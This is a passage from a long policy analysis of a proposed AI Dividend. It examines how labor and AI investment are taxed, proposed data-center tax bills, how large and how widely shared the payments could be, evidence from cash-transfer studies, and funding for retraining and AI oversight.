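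## Changing how labor and AI investment are taxed

The last part of Bores's plan would allow less depreciation for AI investment "when it leads to less work" and make hiring cheaper. Bores argues that the current tax code is "actively subsidizing job elimination" where AI replaces workers. He is right that payroll tax makes workers more expensive. But companies can write off wages as well as AI investment, so the write-off gives AI less of an advantage over workers than he suggests.

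### Hiring, subscribing and buying hardware

Suppose a company can fill a role with an employee paid $100,000 a year or with AI subscriptions that cost the same. The company pays the 21 percent federal tax on its profits and can deduct either expense in full in the year it pays. For the employee, it also owes a 7.65 percent payroll tax (6.2 percent for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare), which it can deduct too.

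| | Employee | AI subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | $0 |
| Tax saved through the deduction | $22,606 | $21,000 |
| Cost after tax | $85,044 | $79,000 |

The whole gap of about $6,000 comes from payroll tax. Employers pay a lower rate on high salaries because the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. On a $400,000 salary, the employer owes about $17,200, or 4.3 percent. Employers therefore pay a higher rate on a claims adjuster's salary than on that of a highly paid engineer who builds software to replace adjusters.

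Hardware is different. If a company bought $1 million of servers and deducted $200,000 a year for five years, it would save $42,000 in tax each year, starting immediately. With bonus depreciation, it would save the whole $210,000 in the first year. The total is the same, but money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the five years of savings are worth about $181,000 today, so bonus depreciation is worth about $29,000, or 2.9 percent of the servers' price.

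The ordinary rules are a little more generous than splitting the deductions evenly across years. Computers count as five-year property, and the larger deductions come early, according to a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren from the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress. The deductions run over six tax years because the first counts as half a year.

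| Year | Deduction with bonus depreciation | Deduction under the ordinary rules | Extra tax without bonus depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $168,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $320,000 | −$67,200 |
| 3 | $0 | $192,000 | −$40,320 |
| 4 | $0 | $115,200 | −$24,192 |
| 5 | $0 | $115,200 | −$24,192 |
| 6 | $0 | $57,600 | −$12,096 |

Without bonus depreciation, the company pays $168,000 more tax in the first year and gets all of it back over the next five. The delay costs it about $26,000 in today's money. Two employees earning $100,000 a year each would make $1 million over the same five years, and the payroll tax on their wages would cost the company about $52,000 in today's money after the deduction. Even for hardware, then, payroll tax favors machines over people about twice as much as bonus depreciation does.

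A change to depreciation would affect the tax bill of whoever owns the servers, usually a cloud company, but not that of a company that subscribes to AI. A bank that cut 100 jobs and bought subscriptions would keep every deduction it has now, though the cloud company might raise its prices. If hardware makes up half of what a provider charges, passing on the full cost of the delayed deductions would add about 1.6 percent, or $1,600 on a $100,000 subscription. That is about a fifth of the $7,650 in payroll tax an employer owes on a $100,000 salary.

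It would also miss many AI developers. A developer that rents its computing power already deducts the rent right away, and one that makes no profit cannot use a bigger deduction yet, though it can carry the loss forward to later years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, own large data centers and have profits to shelter. Using figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, Ramzanali puts Amazon's effective federal tax rate at 1.4 percent and Alphabet's at 7.9 percent. Bonus depreciation is one of several tax breaks behind those rates.

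### Does labor face a much higher tax than machines?

The best-known evidence for Bores's view is a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They estimated that labor is taxed at an effective rate of 25.5 percent, and software and equipment at 5 percent, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The labor rate includes personal income tax, payroll tax and benefits such as employers' pension and health contributions. Also counting programs like cash transfers and unemployment insurance as an implicit tax on work raises it to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment combines corporate tax with investors' own taxes, and accounts for depreciation and the interest deduction.

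The tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and then to 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Changes in depreciation rules explain about half of the fall. Congress let bonus depreciation shrink starting in 2023, but permanently restored it in full in 2025.

In the economists' model, this imbalance leads companies to automate work that people could do about as well. They call this "so-so automation," which displaces workers without raising productivity much. The best tax rates in the model are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital, and adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent. If Congress kept the present rates, the next best option would be a 10.15 percent automation tax, which would raise employment by 1.14 percent. Companies would then replace a worker only when a machine cut the cost of the task by more than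 10.15 percent.

The 20-point gap is much wider than the gap in the example above because it includes taxes that workers and investors pay themselves. A company choosing between an employee and a subscription doesn't pay the employee's income tax, so that tax affects the choice only if it leads people to demand higher pay. The estimate is therefore evidence about the whole economy over time, and it doesn't show that any given company gets a better write-off for AI than for staff.

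Two critics focus on the write-off. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, notes that companies have always been able to deduct pay in full. The 2025 law gave short-lived equipment the same treatment, but most long-lived assets are still treated worse. The owner of a data center building, for example, deducts its cost over 39 years, so the deductions on a $1 million building are worth about $69,000 today, compared with $210,000 for the same amount spent on wages or servers.

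In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel of the Cato Institute calls immediate deduction "equal treatment" rather than a subsidy. He thinks the 5 percent figure comes largely from mishandling the timing of deductions. In his own comparison, corporate profit is taxed at 21 percent, and the rest is taxed at up to 23.8 percent when it reaches the shareholder. The combined top rate is about 40 percent, close to the top rate of 40.8 percent on wages. The average federal rate on labor is 17 percent, by a Treasury estimate he cites, and the average on investment is mostly between the mid-20s and mid-30s.

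Other economists estimate a rate far below 5 percent. Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center put the effective tax rate on computer equipment at minus 46 percent, according to Pomerleau's *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (2026). At that rate, an investment that earned 5 percent before tax would earn 7.3 percent after tax.

These numbers can all be roughly right because they describe different investments. With a full write-off, the government is like a partner who puts up 21 percent of the money and takes 21 percent of the proceeds. Suppose $1 million of servers brings in $1.08 million a year later, just enough to be worth buying at an 8 percent discount rate. The company then owes $226,800 in tax, which is worth $210,000 in today's money. That equals what the company saved from the write-off, so the government gains nothing. If the servers bring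 in $2 million instead, the government's net gain is about $179,000 in today's money, or 21 percent of the profit beyond the 8 percent return. The effective corporate tax rate therefore rises from zero on a barely worthwhile investment toward the full 21 percent on a hugely profitable one.

Borrowing can push the tax rate below zero, because the company also deducts the interest. Suppose the servers bring in only $1.07 million and the company borrows at 8 percent. Without taxes, it would lose $10,000. With the write-off, it needs to borrow only $790,000, and it makes about $5,400 after deducting the interest and paying its tax. In *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, Batchelder (2026) objects to this effect in particular. Bores's word "subsidizing" is accurate in this case, though limits on interest deductions restrict how much a company can gain this way.

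Michel defends leaving the ordinary return on an investment untaxed, as a full write-off does, because people invest out of wages on which they have already paid tax. Batchelder replies that this income goes mostly to the very wealthy, and that immediate deduction costs about $2 trillion over ten years compared with deducting equipment roughly as it wears out. Their dispute is much older than AI, and readers can judge Bores's claim without settling it. Michel is right that the deduction treats servers and salaries alike when a company spends its own money, but Bores has a point when a company borrows to build data centers.

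### "When it leads to less work"

To apply Bores's condition, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would have to know how many people a company would have employed without AI, which tax returns don't show. For example, an insurer might buy $10 million of servers and grow from 500 employees to 550, when it would otherwise have grown to 700. A bank might buy the same servers and shrink from 1,000 employees to 950 because it lost customers. Simply comparing headcounts before and after would penalize the bank and let the insurer keep its deduction.

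Outsourcing makes it even harder to count the jobs lost to AI. If a retailer moves 200 call-center jobs to a contractor, its payroll shrinks though the amount of work stays the same. If the contractor then replaces 150 of those workers with AI while winning other clients, its staff may still grow, and neither company appears to have cut jobs because of AI.

A new company may replace workers it never employed. A start-up that does the work of 100 people with ten employees has laid off nobody, so it would get its full deduction. An older competitor that shrank from 100 employees to 60 could lose part of its deduction, although it still employs six times as many people as the start-up.

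The biggest problem is that the company claiming the deduction is usually not the one cutting jobs. A cloud company, which may itself be hiring, buys the chips and rents them to thousands of customers. The IRS would have to trace each chip to the customers who used it and then check their payrolls. If it looked only at the owner's staff, the condition would mostly affect companies that run AI on their own servers, and they could avoid it by renting chips instead.

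Timing is also a problem, because a company claims bonus depreciation in the year it starts using the equipment but may not cut jobs until two or three years later. Congress could require the company to repay part of the benefit, much as a business must now when it stops using a company car mainly for work. That would mean auditing employment decisions for years after each purchase.

That effort would protect very little, because losing the deduction would almost never change a company's decision to replace workers. Bonus depreciation on $10 million of servers is worth about $260,000. If those servers replace 20 people paid $100,000 each, the company saves $2 million a year in wages.

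Congress could apply the condition to the whole country rather than to each company, reducing deductions for all AI equipment once the dividend's own trigger is met. This would be easy to administer, but companies would rush to buy equipment before the change, and the tax on investment would probably rise in the middle of a recession.

Ramzanali's list of automation taxes includes "labor-capital tax parity," a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. A layoff tax falls on the employer that cuts the job, and no one has to decide whether AI was the cause. The United States already has a mild version, because employers' unemployment insurance rates depend on their record of layoffs. Muresianu argues that this link makes employers wary of hiring people who seem risky, such as those changing careers, and encourages them to use contractors. If he is right, a larger layoff tax would work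 against Bores's other aim of making hiring cheaper.

### Ending the write-off for data centers

Two Democratic senators have proposed tax changes based only on equipment. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) on July 21, 2026. The bill would bar companies from claiming bonus depreciation for property in an AI data center, whether or not that property had replaced any workers. It would also require them to report how much electricity and water their data centers use.

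The bill counts a facility as an AI data center if at least 20 percent of it is used to develop or run AI. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill doesn't specify how to measure that share. It could differ depending on whether it is measured by electricity, floor space or chip time, and a data center with $1 billion of equipment would lose about $26 million by going from 19 percent to 21. The bill also exempts buildings with a high rating for environmental efficiency, which may be good energy policy but is unrelated to jobs.

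Lautz and his colleagues at the Tax Foundation expect the bill to raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with a range of about $17 billion to $47 billion. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much of the equipment would meet the 20 percent test. Senate Democrats have asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much the 2025 law cut their AI-related taxes (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*), and the companies' answers would help narrow the range.

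The average of $3 billion a year is about what a 3 percent token tax would raise at today's sales, but the amount would vary widely from year to year. The bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and $1.9 billion in 2032, then lose money from 2034 as companies claimed the deductions they had postponed, as in the $1 million example. An AI Dividend might not start until the 2030s, so Congress would have to save the early revenue to help fund it. The estimate assumes that investment growth slows after 2030. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, companies might still be building fast enough that newly postponed deductions would exceed the older ones being claimed.

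An American company could not regain bonus depreciation by moving its servers abroad, because the tax code already denies it to equipment used mainly outside the United States. This weakens the warning by Lautz and colleagues that the bill could drive data centers overseas, though another country might offer tax breaks of its own.

The deduction also doesn't seem to have a large effect on total investment. Keightley and Gravelle (2025), in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, estimate that the 2025 changes reduced the cost of business capital by 2.3 percent and would raise investment by 1.4 percent. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimates a similar increase of 1.5 percent for a package that also includes provisions on research costs and interest. Taking the deduction away from data centers would slow automation only slightly, so it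 would do little to hurt growth or save jobs.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would go further. On October 23, he released draft legislation that would end bonus depreciation, research credits and some other tax breaks for data centers and impose a new excise tax on their operators, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Alongside it, he released a separate draft to expand unemployment insurance and support people who retrain after losing work to AI.

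The design dates from August, when the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) described an excise tax set at a low single-digit percentage of an operator's revenue. Small corporate computer rooms would be exempt, and most operators would get relief for equipment from before 2024. A data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would owe a fifth less tax.

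The staff also dealt with companies that use their own data centers and so have no sales to tax. For the largest operators, the government would total costs such as equipment, wages and electricity, add a typical profit margin, and treat the result as the operator's minimum revenue. Drafters of a token tax could use this method for in-house AI, since it doesn't depend on a token count.

Wyden's staff argue that companies spending roughly $700 billion a year on data centers don't need tax breaks to encourage them. This is a good reason to end the tax breaks and collect the revenue, but it is nearly the opposite of Bores's reason, because ending them won't save any jobs if they don't affect what companies build.

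The excise tax has drawn more criticism than the loss of the deduction. Michel (2026) warns that because the tax applies to revenue, it could take more than 100 percent of an operator's profit. An operator with $100 of revenue and $90 of costs would owe $4 under a 4 percent tax, or 40 percent of its profit. With $98 of costs, it would owe twice its profit. Operators would presumably raise their prices before then, which would pass some of the tax on to their customers and raise the usual objection to taxing what businesses buy. The real estate industry's newsletter, Roundtable Weekly, calls the loss of existing tax breaks a discriminatory penalty because other kinds of investment would keep them.

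### Neutral treatment

ITEP would change depreciation rules more broadly, to put AI and automation on a "roughly neutral footing relative to labor" (quoted in Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). It would also tax capital gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. The Tax Foundation wants neutrality too, but it means an immediate deduction for everything, which is roughly the treatment ITEP regards as a bias toward machines.

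Neutral tax treatment could mean that a company deducts the cost of equipment as it loses value. This might change little for AI chips because they go out of date so quickly. If $1 million of servers were worthless after three years and the company deducted their cost evenly over that time, it would be about $15,000 worse off than with bonus depreciation, or 1.5 percent of the price.

Ending bonus depreciation for all equipment would remove the need to define AI, but most of the companies affected would have little to do with AI. Technology companies claimed 13 percent of all bonus depreciation in 2022, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, and the rest went to farmers, factories, shops, landlords and many others. The committee estimated that restoring the full deduction in 2025 would cost $362.7 billion over ten years, so repealing it would raise substantial revenue for a time. Batchelder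 makes a reasonable case for repeal, but that case doesn't depend on AI, and repeal would bring many more opponents into the debate over Bores's plan.

### Making it cheaper to hire

Lower payroll taxes would narrow the tax gap between employing a person and subscribing to an AI service, while depreciation reform would barely change it. In a model by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, the tax cuts on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government more than $162,000 for each job they created. Cutting taxes on labor instead, at the same total cost, would have created jobs for less than $46,000 each, partly because companies would have automated less.

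Michel doubts that employers' payroll tax discourages hiring much. Economists generally assume that workers bear the tax through lower pay. An employer with $100,000 to spend on a role would offer about $92,900 and send the rest to the government. If Congress abolished the tax, pay would rise to $100,000, so hiring a person instead of using an AI system would cost the employer the same as before. This argument also weakens the case for using a token tax to offset the payroll tax.

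But pay adjusts slowly, and in jobs near the minimum wage it can't legally fall to offset the tax. AI also makes the tax more likely to eliminate jobs, even when workers bear all of it through lower pay. If an AI system can do a job for $100,000, no employer will spend more than that on a person, so after payroll tax the worker must accept $92,900 or lose the job, and some will refuse. A payroll tax cut would help workers whether it led to more hiring or higher pay, and Bores would presumably welcome either.

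The obstacle to cutting employers' payroll tax is the cost. Employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in taxable wages, so each percentage point off their tax rate would cost roughly $100 billion a year. The $3 billion a year from Warner's bill would pay for a cut of 0.03 percentage points, or $30 on a $100,000 salary. Abolishing the employer's share would cost around $800 billion a year.

Congress would have to replace that money, because Social Security is already on course to exhaust its reserves in the early 2030s. When Congress cut the worker's share of the payroll tax by 2 percentage points in 2011 and 2012, it made up Social Security's loss from general revenue, in effect by borrowing. That was sensible for a temporary cut in a weak economy but would be hard to sustain for decades. Bores warns that AI could shrink payroll tax revenue, and cutting the rate would add to the shortfall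 unless Congress raised another large tax. Muresianu favors a value-added tax, which would also fall on retired and unemployed people when they shop. ITEP's higher taxes on capital gains would fall mainly on the wealthy but would raise less predictable revenue.

A cut limited to new jobs would be much cheaper. In 2010, Congress let employers skip the 6.2 percent Social Security tax for the rest of the year on people they hired after at least 60 days out of work. Exempting a job that pays $50,000 from the employer's entire 7.65 percent payroll tax for a full year would cost $3,825. If three out of four of those hires would have happened anyway, the government would spend $15,300 for each extra job, far less than the $46,000 in the model. Employers might replace existing staff with people who qualified, so the law should require their total payroll to grow. They already report that figure to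 the IRS every quarter, and the rule wouldn't require anyone to determine how much AI had affected it.

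## Setting the size of the payments and who receives them

Bores has not named an amount, so a drafter would have to base it on the expected revenue. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* puts the number of US adults at 269.8 million in July 2025. Paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost about $270 billion. A 3 percent token tax would raise about $3 billion at today's sales, or $11 per adult. In the earlier example, the warrants on a company that grew to $10 trillion were worth $545 billion, which would fund a single payment of about $2,000 per adult.

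### How far AI revenue would have to grow

| Payment to each adult | Yearly cost | AI sales needed with a 3 percent tax | AI sales needed with a 10 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a year | $27 billion | $900 billion | $270 billion |
| $1,000 a year | $270 billion | $9 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| $500 a month | $1.6 trillion | $54 trillion | $16 trillion |
| $1,000 a month | $3.2 trillion | $108 trillion | $32 trillion |

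With AI sales at about $100 billion, Congress would need a 270 percent tax to pay everyone $1,000 a year. At a 10 percent rate, sales would have to grow 27-fold, which would take almost five years if they doubled every year. At 3 percent, reaching the required sales at that pace would take about six and a half years. A 30 percent tax would require only $900 billion in sales, but customers would buy noticeably less at that rate.

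A token tax could not pay for a monthly basic income. Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" would have given every adult $1,000 a month, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). A 10 percent tax on AI sales could fund that only if those sales were about as large as the whole American economy is now. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute told Semafor that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. His figure implies about 308 million recipients. Paying all 342 million residents, including children, would cost $4.1 trillion.

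Warrants do better only if the government invests the proceeds instead of handing them out at once. A $545 billion fund that paid out 5 percent a year would give each adult about $100 annually. Paying each adult $1,000 a year would take a $5.4 trillion fund, or the proceeds from ten companies as successful as the one in the example. According to Fortune (2026), Bernie Sanders estimates that the much larger stake he proposes would pay every American $1,000 a year from a $7 trillion fund.

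*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) asks how productive AI would have to be before the government could afford a transfer worth 11 percent of national output, which is now roughly $1,000 a month for every adult. If the government collected its current share of AI's gains, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as existing automation. For a transfer worth a share *b* of output, the threshold γ changes according to this formula:

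γ(b) = γ(0.11) × (b / 0.11)^0.66

Cutting the payments from 11 to 5 percent of output lowers the threshold from 5.6 to about 3.3. Keeping them at 11 percent but collecting a third of AI's gains lowers it to 3.2. In this model, collecting a larger public share of the gains helps about as much as cutting the payments by more than half. This matters for Bores's plan because its "modest" token tax would collect a small share.

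He also has to choose between a fixed amount and one that varies with revenue. He writes that "as AI scales, so does the safety net," which suggests that he wants it to vary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends linking a basic income to national output or total capital, because an equal payment leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. If one household has an income of $20,000 and another has $200,000, they are still $180,000 apart after each receives $1,000. But variance understates the benefit to the poorer household, whose income rises by 5 percent while the richer one's rises by half a percent. A stronger reason to link the payment to output is that a fixed sum would shrink relative to a growing economy. But households also need to know in advance how much they can count on for expenses such as rent, so Congress should at least guarantee a minimum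 for each year.

### Saving, borrowing or using general revenue

If the government collects the tax before the payments start, the obvious choice is to save the money. Saving $3 billion a year for five years at 4 percent interest would produce about $16 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $60 to each adult.

If AI sales doubled every year, the tax would raise $93 billion over five years, enough for $345 each, and then $96 billion in the sixth year alone. When revenue doubles annually, the total saved is always slightly less than the next year's revenue. A reserve is therefore small if AI grows slowly, and annual revenue soon exceeds it if AI grows quickly. It would be most useful in the first months of payments, or in a recession that also hit AI companies.

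Alaska has the best-known American example of such a fund. The fund invests oil royalties in a diversified portfolio and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, according to Harris Public Policy. The state protects the principal so that the fund can keep paying after the oil runs out. An insurance fund must be able to spend its principal in an emergency, so Bores could not copy Alaska's rules exactly.

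Alaska also shows that politicians can cut a popular dividend. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the state's roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. A future Congress would find it even easier to spend an AI reserve on other things if the reserve held several hundred billion dollars and had never paid anybody.

The reserve's choice of assets also matters. If it bought Treasury bonds, as Social Security does, the government would be lending to itself and would have to tax or borrow to make the payments. Shares are claims on companies instead, but their prices would probably have fallen in the kind of recession that triggers the payments.

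The government could instead borrow against future AI revenue. States do something similar when their unemployment insurance funds run out. They borrow from the Treasury, and employers repay the loans through higher taxes. But at 4 percent, the interest on $270 billion, enough for one year of $1,000 payments, would be $10.8 billion a year, more than three times what the token tax raises now. If AI stayed cheap, the tax might never repay the loan.

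General revenue is the most dependable source. Congress used it, mostly by borrowing, for three rounds of pandemic payments that cost more than $800 billion in total. Each adult received $1,200 in the March 2020 round, $600 in the December 2020 round and $1,400 in the March 2021 round, according to Corinth and Mayhew (2026) in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. The drawback for Bores is that ordinary taxpayers would pay for the dividend instead of AI companies.

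It seems best for the government to collect the tax from the start, save it, and let the Treasury advance a limited sum if the reserve runs short. This puts some of the risk on taxpayers, but they can bear it more easily than someone who has just lost a job.

### Everyone, or only displaced workers

Payments could be much larger if fewer people received them. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI puts 132,000 people a year out of work. The $3 billion that would give every adult $11 would give each of those people about $22,700. In the most severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, roughly 14 million fewer people would be working. The money needed to give every adult $1,000 would then be enough to give each of those 14 million about $19,000.

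The journalist Ezra Klein raised this problem with Bores in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026). He imagined a truck driver who earns $80,000 to $120,000, loses his job to autonomous trucks and gets a basic income of $37,000. Klein would get the same check while keeping his job as a podcast host. Paying every adult that amount would cost about $10 trillion a year, well over the federal budget, and still wouldn't replace the driver's lost wages.

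Bores agreed that a basic income "by itself is insufficient," much as he had told Zeballos-Roig of Quartz in December. He would combine it with tax changes and retraining. He also suggested that governments might keep requiring some licenses for five or ten years after AI can do the work, so that people who had trained for them could earn something from them. Klein replied that in the taxi business this would protect the owners of medallions (the permits to operate a cab) rather than the drivers.

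#### The precedent of trade adjustment assistance

Congress has tried before to help people hurt by a particular economic change. Trade Adjustment Assistance, created in 1962, offered training and extended income support to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. A group of workers, their union or their employer filed a petition, and Department of Labor investigators decided whether imports or moving work abroad had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Some workers aged 50 and over could instead get wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to a limit.

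Proving that trade caused a job loss was easier than it would be for AI, because customs officials record imports and a factory's move to Mexico is easy to see. Trade adjustment assistance still reached few of the people who needed it. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied places that faced heavy competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. Government transfers rose in those places, but trade adjustment assistance made up well under 1 percent of the increase. Far more of it came through disability, retirement and medical programs. The Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers for the program in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed.

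A program for displaced workers also leaves out people who never got a first job. A 22-year-old applying for programming jobs that companies no longer fill can't show that she was laid off, although the clearest evidence of harm from AI concerns people her age. Such a program would miss people who keep their jobs but earn less because AI now does the skilled part of the work.

Congress could avoid having to determine what caused each job loss by improving unemployment insurance for everyone who loses a job. Brookings describes proposals to replace more of the higher incomes of white-collar workers. In a state that caps benefits at $500 a week, they replace only 22 percent of the pay of a programmer who earned $120,000 a year. But ordinary unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so the 22-year-old would need a separate allowance while she looked for work.

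The fairest of these options depends on which of Bores's arguments Congress accepts. The truck driver and the podcaster have equal claims to payment for the public's data, but the truck driver has a much larger claim to insurance. Bores also writes that the dividend would give Americans "a floor to stand on," but $1,000 a year is too little to do that. Until revenue from taxes on AI is many times larger, spending it on people without work, whatever the reason, and adding a payment for everyone later would do more good.

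A universal payment would still have limits on who receives it. Paying $1,000 to every adult would cost $270 billion, and including the country's 72 million children would raise that to $342 billion. Including children would also send more money to the households with the most people to feed.

### How cash affects work

Two American studies are especially useful for predicting how people would respond to the dividend, because one covers a small permanent payment and the other a large temporary one.

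Alaska's dividend is small. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts it at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for an average household. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

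Some Alaskans may have worked less, but Jones and Marinescu suggest that residents also spent more, which led local businesses to hire more people. An AI Dividend might not have the same effect nationwide. Buyers outside Alaska pay for most of its oil, so the dividend brings new money into the state, but Americans would pay much of the token tax themselves through higher prices. Other researchers whom Corinth and Mayhew cite also found that the Alaska dividend reduced work somewhat.

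The large payment comes from an experiment by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund. Researchers randomly chose 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes below three times the poverty line. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40 percent. In the final survey, 96 percent of participants responded.

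Compared with the group that got $50:

- the share of recipients in the labor market was 4.1 percentage points lower;
- recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much;
- household income, not counting the payments, fell by 28 cents for every dollar received.

A household that received $1,000 therefore ended up about $720 better off. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no increase in time spent on childcare or looking for work, and no improvement in job quality. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but this effect had faded by the second.

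Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute counted 122 basic income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. The 30 that assigned people at random and reported employment raised it by an average of 0.8 percentage point. But in the four of those with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

The larger pilots deserve more weight. Half of the 30 had 151 or fewer recipients, and their results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20 points, largely because of chance. The typical pilot also lost track of more than a third of its participants. The largest, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55 percent of its participants, so size does not guarantee quality.

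#### What the studies cannot show

None of these studies tested cash payments in an economy that was short of jobs. Participants in Illinois who worked less were usually giving up work they could have had. If AI had eliminated that work, they would not have had that choice. And if jobs were scarce, a person who left one would make room for someone else, so a 4-point drop in participation might reduce total employment very little.

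Landry (2024) points out in *Guaranteed Income Pilots* that the experiments' designers also never had to decide how the government would raise the money. He finds that payments lasting nine to 36 months did not transform recipients' lives, and that the results support neither the strongest claims for basic income nor the strongest claims against it. People who expected the payments to last for life might be more willing to leave work, or to risk training for a new career.

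A large dividend could lead people to leave the labor force, and low labor force participation is one of the conditions in Bores's trigger that keep the dividend going. The payments might then continue after the original problem had passed. A national effect a quarter as large as the one in the OpenResearch trial would lower participation by one point, enough by itself to meet the one-point rule discussed earlier. Judging by Alaska, a dividend of $1,000 a year probably would not have this effect. For anything close to $1,000 a month, Congress should subtract an estimate of the dividend's own effect on participation before deciding whether payments continue.

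### Getting the money to people

The pandemic payments show that the federal government can send cash quickly to people it already has on file. President Trump signed the law authorizing the first round on March 27, 2020, and the IRS made the first deposits about two weeks later. Paper checks took longer, and people who earned too little to have to file a tax return often got nothing at first. That September, the IRS was still mailing letters to about nine million people who seemed eligible but had not claimed their money.

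Some of the gaps would hurt the people Bores worries about. The first two rounds paid nothing for adult dependents, which excluded many college students. Congress corrected this in March 2021. The payments also shrank for single people with incomes above $75,000, and the IRS usually used an old tax return to determine income. A programmer who earned $120,000 in 2019 and lost her job in April 2020 had to wait until she filed her next return to get the full payment. An AI Dividend with an income limit would delay payments to newly displaced professionals in the same way.

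Congress could instead send everyone the same amount and tax it. Somebody in the 22 percent bracket would owe $220 in tax on a $1,000 payment, while a person with no other income would keep it all. The pandemic payments were tax-free, but Alaskans owe federal income tax on their state dividend.

A dividend could reduce recipients' other benefits. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, pays up to $994 a month in 2026 and falls by a dollar for nearly every dollar of other unearned income. A recipient who got a $1,000 monthly dividend would lose $980 in benefits and gain only $20. To avoid such losses, the organizers of the OpenResearch trial excluded people on disability benefits and those in subsidized housing. Illinois passed a law so that participants could keep food aid, Medicaid and help with childcare. In Texas, the organizers managed to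 protect only Medicaid and energy assistance. To protect benefits nationwide, Congress would have to exempt the dividend, as it did the pandemic payments.

The law should also set a minimum payment. Splitting $11 into monthly deposits of 92 cents would make little sense. If the minimum were $100, the Treasury would need $27 billion before it could pay everyone, and until then the money could go to the program's other purposes.

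### Dividing the money among cash, training and oversight

While revenue is small, training and AI oversight should be funded before the payments, because a billion dollars would do far more for them than for a universal payment. Taking $300 million out of $3 billion for oversight would reduce each adult's payment from about $11 to $10. The $300 million could pay for more than 1,000 specialists at $250,000 each, including benefits and overhead.

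*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends using AI taxes to fund oversight steadily, partly because governments struggle to compete with companies for technical staff. Bores made a similar point about expertise to Klein. But in his article, oversight gets money only after job losses have met the trigger. An agency can't hire inspectors on that basis, and dangerous models might well appear while employment is still high. Congress should give oversight a fixed yearly budget from the start and make only the payments depend on the trigger.

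Training has the same timing problem, since it takes months or years, and its record is weaker. Bores conceded to Klein that retraining programs have "a really bad track record," though he would still invest in community colleges. Voters seem more confident. In a June poll for Working Families Power, an advocacy group, 85 percent of working-class voters supported large retraining and apprenticeship programs for workers whose jobs AI changes, according to Common Dreams.

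The evidence on trade adjustment assistance is less bleak than Bores suggests. The research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning less four years later. But people who entered the program may have had worse prospects to begin with. The economist Benjamin Hyman addressed this by comparing workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. In his study, workers who got the training earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, which suggests the new skills went out of date.

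Programs that train people for specific jobs in growing industries have done better, raising earnings by more than 10 percent in several randomized trials. But they screen applicants carefully and work with employers who have vacancies. A large national program could not be so selective, and AI might take over those jobs before the students finished the course. Wage insurance is a useful alternative for older workers because it pays them to take an available job right away, so they don't have to guess which skills will last.

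### Casar's case for jobs

Casar would spend the revenue on jobs because he thinks most Americans would rather work than live on a small basic income. He thinks there is plenty for them to do, from repairing infrastructure to caring for the elderly.

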